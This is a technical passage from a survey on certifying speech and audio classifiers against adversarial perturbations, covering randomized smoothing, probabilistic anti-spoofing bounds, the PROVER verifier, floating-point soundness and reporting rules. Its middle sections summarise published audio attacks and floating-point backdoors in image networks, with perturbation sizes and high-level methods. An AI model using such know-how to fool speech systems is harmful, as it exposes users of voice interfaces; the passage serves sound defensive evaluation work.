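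$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\phi), \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\langle g(s),\, c_1 - c_2\rangle}{2\,\|c_1 - c_2\|_2}.$$

When $g(s)$ is equally far from both speakers, $\phi$ is one half and the radius is zero. The formula limits the radius even for a perfect network. If every noisy copy landed exactly on $c_1$, and $c_2$ were orthogonal to $c_1$, $\phi$ would be only 0.85 and the radius $1.05\sigma$. A unanimous vote over labels gives a radius three times as large. This is consistent with Korzh and colleagues' finding that ordinary smoothing over class probabilities yields larger radii, although it requires a classifier that outputs those probabilities.

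Korzh and colleagues tested two networks on three-second clips of 118 speakers from the VoxCeleb collection, with 1,118 speakers enrolled and $\sigma = 0.01$. Smoothing raised the equal error rate, the rate at which false acceptances and false rejections balance, from 0.34% to 0.89% for ECAPA-TDNN and from 1.17% to 1.40% for the Pyannote model. With up to 100,000 noisy copies, the computation took about 120 seconds for ECAPA-TDNN and 30 seconds for Pyannote. The paper plots the certified accuracies but doesn't list them, and it describes the gain over an earlier method for embeddings as marginal. Attacks did much less damage than the certificates allowed for, but the researchers caution that stronger attacks exist.

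The certificate's guaranteed confidence is well below $1-\alpha$ when many speakers are enrolled. The method needs a correct confidence interval for the distance to each enrolled speaker and another for $\phi$. For $K$ speakers, the paper gives the probability of at least one error as $1 - (1-\alpha)^{K+1}$, which is 67% with the default $\alpha = 0.001$ and $K = 1118$. The true error rate is probably far lower because the intervals are conservative, but the paper's formula doesn't guarantee this. Dividing $\alpha$ by 1,119 would limit the overall error probability to 0.001 and widen the safety margin on $\phi$ by only about 40%.

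The method applies to speaker identification but not to speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person and so has no second-closest speaker.

### Bounding the probability of an error

*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for detectors that separate genuine from synthetic speech. Its method, PV-VASM, draws the parameters of a transformation at random and bounds the probability that the detector mislabels the result, but it doesn't show that the label never changes. If a detector failed only for volume changes between 3.00 and 3.01 dB, a random change from a 20 dB range would cause an error with probability 0.0005, so PV-VASM could pass the detector at a threshold of 0.001. A sound verifier would have to reject it, and an attacker could cause the error by choosing a change of 3.005 dB.

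The bound uses $Z$, the probability that the detector assigns to the correct class after the transformation. For any negative $t$,

$$\Pr[Z < 1/2] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{t(Z - 1/2)}\right],$$

because the exponential is never negative and exceeds 1 whenever $Z$ is below one half. PV-VASM estimates the right-hand side from several batches of random transformations, takes the largest batch average and divides it by 0.9 for safety.

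The experiments used 300 correctly classified clips and a detector built on a large pretrained speech encoder. The table gives the share of clips for which the bound fell below each threshold, after 20,000 random transformations per clip (6,000 for background noise).

| Change | Range | Below 0.00001 | Below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Volume | −10 to +20 dB | 88.0% | 89.3% |
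| Low-pass filter | cutoff 2.5 to 3 kHz | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| Pitch | 6 semitones up or down | 58.7% | 62.3% |
| Background noise | 15 to 30 dB below the speech | 34.7% | 46.0% |
| Recorded room echoes | one public collection | 8.0% | 11.0% |

20,000 draws are too few to support the bounds in the column for 0.00001. Suppose a detector fails on one transformation in 10,000 and is fully confident and correct on the rest. There is a 13.5% chance that 20,000 draws miss every failure, and PV-VASM would then report a bound far below 0.00001, with a stated error probability of one in a million. The weak step is its estimate of how much $e^{tZ}$ varies, which it computes from the same draws using an approximation derived for normally distributed data. Clopper–Pearson, which only counts errors, would give a bound of 0.0007 after 20,000 draws without an error. The column for 0.05 doesn't have this problem.

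PV-VASM can also replace the transformation with a speech generator that reads random texts, a case that no set of small perturbations covers. The bound on the probability that the detector accepts the synthetic speech as genuine was 0.14 for the generator Vosk, 0.33 for ElevenLabs and 0.40 for f5. Training the detector further on samples from each generator lowered these bounds to 0.07, 0.20 and 0.23.

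### Where the noise goes

Park and colleagues compare three ways to smooth the same audio classifier: adding noise to the waveform, adding noise to the log-mel features, and adding noise to the waveform and then clipping or rescaling it before classification. All three certificates are valid, but each guarantees something different.

They used 5,074 clips from Speech Commands with 12 labels, and five-second clips from ESC-50. Their main measure is positive-radius certified accuracy, the percentage of all test clips that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius above zero. For waveform smoothing they report these results, with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) calculated as $20\log_{10}(\|s\|_2/R)$:

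| $\sigma$ | Median $R$ | Commands certified | Commands, median SNR | ESC-50 certified | ESC-50, median SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.0080 | 92.25% | 83.98 dB | 68.70% | 90.97 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.0160 | 92.55% | 77.96 dB | 68.53% | 84.95 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.0320 | 92.65% | 71.94 dB | 68.17% | 78.93 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.0640 | 92.10% | 65.92 dB | 65.53% | 72.91 dB |

A lower SNR means a larger certified perturbation. Every median radius in the table equals $3.20\sigma$, the cap for 10,000 copies, so at least half the votes were unanimous. The radii therefore reflect the number of copies more than the classifier's robustness. For the commands, noise eight times as strong reduced accuracy by almost nothing, and a larger $\sigma$ would probably have certified larger perturbations. The 7 dB difference between the two datasets comes from clip length alone, because five seconds of audio at the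 same loudness contain five times the energy.

Smoothing the log-mel features at $\sigma = 0.02$ gave 91.59% on the commands and 68.42% on ESC-50. The ESC-50 result is 2.9 points higher than with waveform smoothing, but the spread reported for the waveform result is just as large. The comparison is also uneven because the same $\sigma$ has different effects in the two spaces. On a natural logarithmic scale, a shift of 0.02 changes a band's energy by about 2% even in a quiet frame, whereas waveform noise of 0.02 can drown out that frame completely.

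Clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 had a much larger effect. At $\sigma = 0.0025$, it lowered certified accuracy from 92.25% to 80.05% on the commands and from 68.70% to 53.70% on ESC-50. Park and colleagues also measured the distance between the clipped and original waveforms, which for the commands was 272 times the size of the added noise.

The cause is mostly the scale of the audio. The SNR figures imply that the clips had a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1, so their louder parts exceeded 1 before any noise was added. Clipping flattened the speech itself, changing the clip by 68% of its norm. If the clips had peaked at 0.9, noise of 0.0025 would never have pushed them to the limit in practice.

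The reported factor for rescaling to a fixed peak is 351, which doesn't match the printed formula. That formula restores the original peak, a small correction that would leave the factor near 1. The code would produce a factor of 350 if it rescaled every waveform to a peak of 1 and a typical clip peaked at 8. Rescaling to the original RMS level left the noise almost unchanged.

With clipping, the certificate covers the same ball around the waveform but applies to the classifier with the clipping step in front of it. Park and colleagues write in their results that clipping changes the set being certified, which contradicts both their theory section and the theorem.

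### Reporting rules for both methods

Park and colleagues ask researchers to report the certified object, where the perturbation enters, how the system sets the volume, the raw radius, the radius relative to the signal, and any processing after the noise.

The first five apply unchanged to abstract interpretation. The sixth needs rewording because a verifier adds no noise, but the verified function must still include any clipping or rescaling between the perturbed waveform and the network. Clipping is easy to include because it consists of two ReLU-like steps. Rescaling by the peak is harder because it divides one uncertain quantity by another.

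The list omits the shape of the set. Park and colleagues had no need to state it because Gaussian smoothing always produces a ball, but a comparison with PROVER depends on the shape.

### Energy and peak

An SNR of 84 dB looks close to a relative level of −80 dB, but the first limits the perturbation's total energy relative to the recording's, and the second limits its largest sample relative to the recording's peak. For a perturbation of $n$ samples,

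$$\max_j |\delta_j| \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\max_j |\delta_j|.$$

The largest box inside a ball of radius $R$ therefore has $\varepsilon = R/\sqrt{n}$, and the largest ball inside a box has $R = \varepsilon$. For one second of audio at 16,000 samples per second, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 126.5, or 42 dB.

Take a command with an RMS level of 1 and a peak of 8, certified at $\sigma = 0.0025$ with $R = 0.008$. The certificate covers a click that changes one sample by 0.008, which is −60 dB relative to the peak. If every sample may change at once, it guarantees the label only up to 0.000063 per sample, or −102 dB. In general, the largest box inside the ball has the relative level

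$$D = -\text{SNR} - 20\log_{10}(\text{peak}/\text{RMS}),$$

which here is −84 − 18 = −102 dB.

PROVER's box at −100 dB would have $\varepsilon = 0.00008$ for this clip. Neither the box nor the ball contains the other, because the click lies outside the box, and a perturbation that moves every sample by the full $\varepsilon$ has a norm of 0.0101 and lies outside the ball.

At $\sigma = 0.02$ the ball is eight times as wide and contains the box at −84 dB. If Park and colleagues' commands peak at about 8, at least half of them reached that radius. PROVER certified 46% of correctly classified commands at −100 dB, which allows each sample to change only about a sixth as much. Smoothing therefore gives the stronger result, even after a conversion that discards most of its ball. However, the comparison involves a different network, 12 labels instead of 35, and a guarantee for a vote over noisy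 copies.

The conversion favours smoothing less as recordings get longer, because the box inside a fixed ball shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. A ten-second recording allows less than a third of the change per sample that a one-second recording does. Korzh and colleagues, citing Hayes (2020), write that smoothing apparently cannot give a certificate for the box that doesn't depend on length.

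## What a certificate guarantees about a deployed speech system

Suppose PROVER has certified a recording of the word "stop" from Speech Commands at −100 dB, so that $\varepsilon$ is one hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak. The certificate proves that the classifier outputs "stop" for every waveform in which each sample differs from the recording's by at most $\varepsilon$. It applies only to the trained weights and ten-band mel front end that PROVER analyzed. If an engineer trains the network for one more step or adds an eleventh band, the certificate no longer applies, because a different function now computes the scores.

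Ryou and colleagues motivate their work with a "stop" command in automated traffic control, and they write that models in noisy places must correctly classify variations such as voice changes. A voice change lies far outside the set of inputs they certify, as do most of the changes a sound can undergo before it reaches a deployed classifier.

### Changes outside the set

A new recording of "stop" needs its own certificate, even if it comes from the same speaker. The share of a test set that the verifier certifies gives only a statistical estimate of how often it would succeed on new recordings.

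Starting the same recording one sample later changes it too much to stay within the −100 dB set. At a sampling rate of 8 kHz, this delay alters a 200 Hz tone by up to 16% of its amplitude, or −16 dB. The tone would stay within the set only if the delay were no longer than 8 nanoseconds, in which sound travels about 0.003 millimetres.

Compression causes large changes too. Even rounding a full-scale 16-bit recording to 8 bits moves samples by up to 128 of the original steps, which is −48 dB. An engineer could certify the decoded recording instead, but that proof would cover only changes made after decoding. A change of one step before encoding can move a sample across a rounding boundary and become a change of 256 steps after decoding.

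Automatic gain control that raises the volume by 1% changes the loudest sample by 1,000 times as much as the −100 dB set allows, so a certificate that covers it must use one of the one-parameter sets for volume.

A device that listens continuously typically classifies a one-second window, moves the window forward by a fraction of a second and classifies again, so each window is a separate input. If a verifier certifies every window that contains the target word, using the same absolute $\varepsilon$ for all of them, then no perturbation of the stream by at most $\varepsilon$ per sample can change any of those windows' labels, or any decision that depends only on those labels. However, many devices respond only when a score passes a threshold, and label certificates don't guarantee that it will. The device must also do nothing when nobody is speaking, and the logarithm makes the bounds loosest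 for near-silent windows.

A transcription system outputs text instead of choosing from a short list of labels. In Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples*, DeepSpeech produces 50 sets of probabilities per second, each covering 26 letters, a space and a blank. The simplest decoder takes the most likely symbol in each frame, then removes repeats and blanks. Proving that this symbol stays more likely than the other 27 in every frame would guarantee an unchanged transcript, and for one second of audio that takes 50 × 27 = 1,350 inequalities. This condition is stricter than necessary, because different symbol sequences can reduce to the same text. But it is not enough for a beam-search decoder, which combines the probabilities of many sequences, so its text can change even if the most likely symbol in every frame stays the same.

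### Certified sizes in 16-bit steps

A 16-bit recording at full volume peaks at about 32,768 steps, so each relative level corresponds to a number of steps.

| Level | $\varepsilon$ in steps | Other 16-bit values allowed per sample |
|---|---|---|
| −70 dB | 10.4 | 20 |
| −80 dB | 3.3 | 6 |
| −90 dB | 1.04 | 2 |
| −100 dB | 0.33 | 0 |
| −110 dB | 0.10 | 0 |

At −100 and −110 dB, the original is the only 16-bit recording in the set. If a system accepts only 16-bit files at the rate the verifier assumed, running the classifier once on the original checks every file in the set that the system accepts, and the certificate adds nothing. For quieter recordings, the same is true at higher levels. The −90 dB set contains another 16-bit recording only if the original peaks at 31,623 steps or more, and the −80 dB set only if it peaks at 10,000 or more.

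The −100 dB set is smaller than the rounding error of the microphone's analog-to-digital converter, which can move a sample by half a step, or −96 dB at full volume. The certificate does cover values between the steps, which occur in 24-bit audio and in software that stores samples as floating-point numbers after changing their volume or sampling rate.

The step counts need a caveat for Speech Commands because Ryou and colleagues first downsampled the recordings from 16 to 8 kHz. They don't specify in their paper whether the perturbation set surrounds the recording before or after downsampling. If it surrounds the downsampled version, several 16-bit originals may fall in the same set.

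For example, we can add one step to every even-numbered sample of the original and subtract one from every odd-numbered sample, which adds a faint 8,000 Hz tone. The eleven-point downsampling filter discussed earlier reduces this tone to about 0.05 steps, which fits even in the −110 dB set of a full-scale recording. The certificate would then cover a change to every sample of the original file, though the change has almost no effect after filtering.

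### How large published attacks are

An improved version of Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech lowered the average perturbation from −31 dB to −38 dB, but it worked reliably only against the simple decoder. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing was easier and took a perturbation of about −45 dB.

An attack on single words matches PROVER's task more closely. Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018), in *Did you hear that?*, attacked a convolutional classifier that was 90% accurate on Speech Commands. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of noisy copies of a recording, selects those that score highest for the wrong word, and combines and mutates them. The algorithm needs only the classifier's output scores. They restricted the noise to the eight lowest bits of some of the samples, so no sample could move by more than 255 steps. Of 4,500 attempts to produce a particular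 wrong word, 87% succeeded. They also report 100% success when any wrong word would do, which is the kind of error a certificate rules out. In a listening test with 23 people, 89% of the answers still named the original word.

The table compares these sizes with −70 dB, the largest perturbation Ryou and colleagues tested on digits, and −100 dB, the size at which they certified 46% of commands.

| Attack | Level | Multiple of −70 dB | Multiple of −100 dB |
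|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen phrase, average | −31 dB | 89 | 2,818 |
| Chosen phrase, improved version | −38 dB | 40 | 1,259 |
| Eight lowest bits, full-scale recording | −42 dB | 25 | 778 |
| Empty transcript | −45 dB | 18 | 562 |

The figure for the eight lowest bits is the limit the attackers set, not the smallest change that works. An attacker who knows the network's weights can use gradients and would probably need a smaller change.

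Attacks played through a loudspeaker face further obstacles. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) lists the loudspeaker's frequency response, interference and background noise as factors that degrade fine perturbations. Carlini and Wagner's examples stop working when played aloud. Making them survive required about 10 dB more distortion for random digital noise at −30 dB and about 15 dB more for MP3 compression. These increases would raise their average distortion to roughly −21 and −16 dB, respectively.

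Later attacks did work through the air. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) presents the first successful one against recurrent transcription networks such as DeepSpeech. *Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) models the path from loudspeaker to microphone as a convolution with the room's impulse response. That convolution alone moves the waveform far outside any set PROVER has certified, so a sample-by-sample certificate doesn't cover such an attack, however quiet the attacker's added sound is.

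Even a quiet room adds more noise than the certificates allow. *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019) reports tests in an anechoic chamber with a noise floor of 36 dBA, where the signal averaged 66.7 dBA at the microphone. The noise was about 31 dB below the signal, which is roughly 90 times the amplitude allowed at −70 dB. The comparison is approximate because these are average levels, not peaks. To deliver a perturbation as small as the certified ones without adding this much noise, an attacker must be able to edit the digital samples directly.

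### Between the certificate and the attack

Loose bounds can prevent a proof, as interval bounds on the front end did for many spoken digits. The gap between certified perturbation sizes and attack sizes therefore doesn't show that PROVER's classifiers are fragile.

For one recording and one network, a certificate and an attack can together narrow down the true robustness. Smaller boxes lie inside larger ones, so there is a single critical size $\varepsilon^*$ below which the label never changes and above which some waveform changes it. If the verifier succeeds at $\varepsilon_{\text{cert}}$ and an attack succeeds at $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$, then

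$$\varepsilon_{\text{cert}} \le \varepsilon^* \le \varepsilon_{\text{attack}}.$$

If the verifier certifies our "stop" at −100 dB and an attack changes its label at −50 dB, the critical size lies between those levels, a range of 50 dB, or a factor of 316 in amplitude. Rerunning the verifier at −95 dB may raise the lower end, and a better attack may reduce the upper end.

However, both results must come from the same network. The attacks in the table targeted DeepSpeech and a convolutional classifier, so they give no upper limit for PROVER's LSTMs. Ryou and colleagues report no attack on their own speech classifiers.

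The same method works for a whole test set at a fixed perturbation size. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) reports results for a network that classifies small colour photographs. Of 10,000 test images, a verifier proved 46.1% robust, attacks succeeded on at least 33.4%, and 20.5% remained undecided. The share of robust images is therefore between 46.1% and 66.6%.

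### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The argument so far assumes that the scores are exact real numbers, but a device computes them in floating point and rounds after almost every operation. In single precision, which stores 24 significant binary digits, computing $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

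Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the outputs the network would produce in exact arithmetic, even if the verifier itself computes with rounded numbers. A practically sound verifier bounds every output that the deployed network can produce.

To test the difference, they hid small sums like the one above inside an image classifier, so that the network changed its predictions when a sum differed from its expected value. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled them in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when the same processor handled them one at a time.

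None of the ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tested detected every backdoor. DeepPoly, on which PROVER builds, found two of the three backdoors that depend on the order of addition. The one it missed was the hardest to trigger and never activated in the eight environments they tried. DeepPoly also missed a backdoor that depends on numerical precision. Still, its protection against rounding doesn't guarantee that its certificates hold on every device.

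Someone had chosen these networks' weights to cause trouble, but Murray also looked for false certificates in ordinary image networks, using a verifier based on Lipschitz constants. This kind of verifier computes a limit $L$ on how fast the margin between two labels can change, and certifies an input if the margin exceeds $L$ times the perturbation size. For three normally trained networks, an attack found no false certificates among test images at the usual perturbation sizes. There were false certificates for images specially constructed to lie close to a decision boundary, at distances of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002.

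Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But single-precision numbers just below one million are 0.0625 apart, so the smaller values that distinguish the digits lose most of their precision. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now provably false.

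A verifier can allow for rounding by requiring a larger margin. If each deployed score differs from its exact value by at most $\eta$ everywhere in the perturbation set, the certificate carries over to the device when

$$z_t - z_i > 2\eta.$$

PROVER (OPT) stops tuning its bounds as soon as this difference is positive, so its certificates may leave almost no room for rounding. Changing the stopping rule would be easy, but finding a reliable $\eta$ is harder.

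Murray's method computes such an allowance for rounding error layer by layer, for networks of ReLU and similar operations. The underlying error bound holds for any order of addition within a fixed number format. In Szász and colleagues' hardest backdoor, a neuron adds 512 ones, a huge number and that number's negative. The exact sum is 512, but some orders of addition give 0. Murray's formula puts the possible error above 512, so the allowance covers the wrong answer of 0.

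Allowing for rounding in the network reduces the number of certificates. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method both classified correctly and certified, first ignoring rounding and then allowing for it in single precision. Murray's figures use measurements from a double-precision run to tighten the allowance. The other method, GPUPoly, runs DeepPoly on graphics processors.

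| Images | Murray, exact | Murray, single precision | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 79.1% | 49.4% | 17.5% |
| Colour photographs | 36.0% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 3.0% |

GPUPoly's single-precision figures come from a modified version that Murray describes as too generous because it counts only part of the rounding. The two methods also certify differently shaped sets, so it is more useful to compare how much each one loses. DeepPoly-style proofs about audio could lose a similar share, but nobody has measured this.

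### Rounding in the audio front end

The Fourier stage is prone to rounding error because each output is a long sum. In PROVER's command front end, a frame has 1,024 samples. The standard worst-case bound on the rounding error in a single-precision sum of that length is $1024 \times 2^{-24} = 2^{-14}$, or 0.000061, times the sum of the absolute values of its terms.

If the samples in a frame average a tenth of the recording's peak, rounding could shift a Fourier sum by up to $0.0000061 \times \text{peak} \times \sum_j |M_{k,j}|$. A perturbation at −110 dB can shift it by at most $0.0000032 \times \text{peak} \times \sum_j |M_{k,j}|$. The worst-case rounding error is almost twice the largest effect of the perturbation the certificate covers. Actual rounding errors are usually much smaller because they partly cancel, but a proof has to use the worst case.

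A device would also normally use the fast Fourier transform, which computes the same 1,024-sample sums in ten stages of short additions. This gives smaller rounding errors than one long sum. PROVER analyses a matrix multiplication instead, and the two methods give identical results only in real arithmetic.

The logarithm then magnifies errors in quiet bands. Suppose a band's energy comes from a single Fourier sum that should be zero. If rounding leaves 0.000001 on one device and 0.0000001 on another, the energies are $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-14}$, and their natural logarithms differ by 4.6. Setting a minimum energy before the classifier takes the logarithm prevents this if the minimum is well above the rounding error.

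Murray's theory doesn't yet cover this pipeline. It requires activation functions that map zero to zero, have a limited slope and introduce no rounding. The logarithm meets none of these conditions, and the sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM also introduce rounding. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible alternative, because its rounding errors are easier to bound. A small speech device may already compute with integers, but the verifier would then have to analyse the integer version of the network.

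### Uses and reporting

Certificates at these sizes are most useful during development. A team choosing between two front ends can run the same verifier on the same recordings and compare the certified shares. One model may have a higher share only because it is easier to verify, for example because it has fewer frames, so the team should attack both models as well. The ranking is more credible if the attacks succeed on fewer recordings for the model with more certificates.

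Verification also suits systems with a fixed set of commands. The maker of a voice-controlled lift could keep 200 reference recordings and rerun the verifier after every software update. Engineers could then direct their attacks and listening tests at any recording that loses its certificate, though such a recording isn't necessarily vulnerable. Each update invalidates the old certificates, so running time matters as much as precision.

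A reader can interpret a certified share only if the report precisely describes the verified function and the perturbation set. Park and colleagues ask for much of this in their rules for randomized smoothing. A report on a deterministic verifier also needs entries for the property, the attacks and the arithmetic. The right-hand column gives these details for Ryou and colleagues' command experiment.

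| What to state | Command experiment at −100 dB |
|---|---|
| Network and front end | ReLU layer and two LSTM layers; 8 kHz, 1,024-sample frames, ten mel bands |
| Where the perturbation enters | Waveform; before or after downsampling not specified |
| Shape and size of the set | Each sample may move independently by 0.001% of the peak |
| Property | Same label out of 35 |
| Recordings tested | 100, all correctly classified; accuracy 80% |
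| Certified | 46% |
| Attack on the same recordings | None reported |
| Arithmetic | Small threshold for the logarithm; no stated bound on rounding in the deployed network |

A reader can't work out how many 16-bit steps a perturbation spans from its relative level alone, so the report should also give each recording's peak or absolute $\varepsilon$. If researchers also publish the verdict for each recording, another team can attack the undecided recordings without rerunning the verifier.
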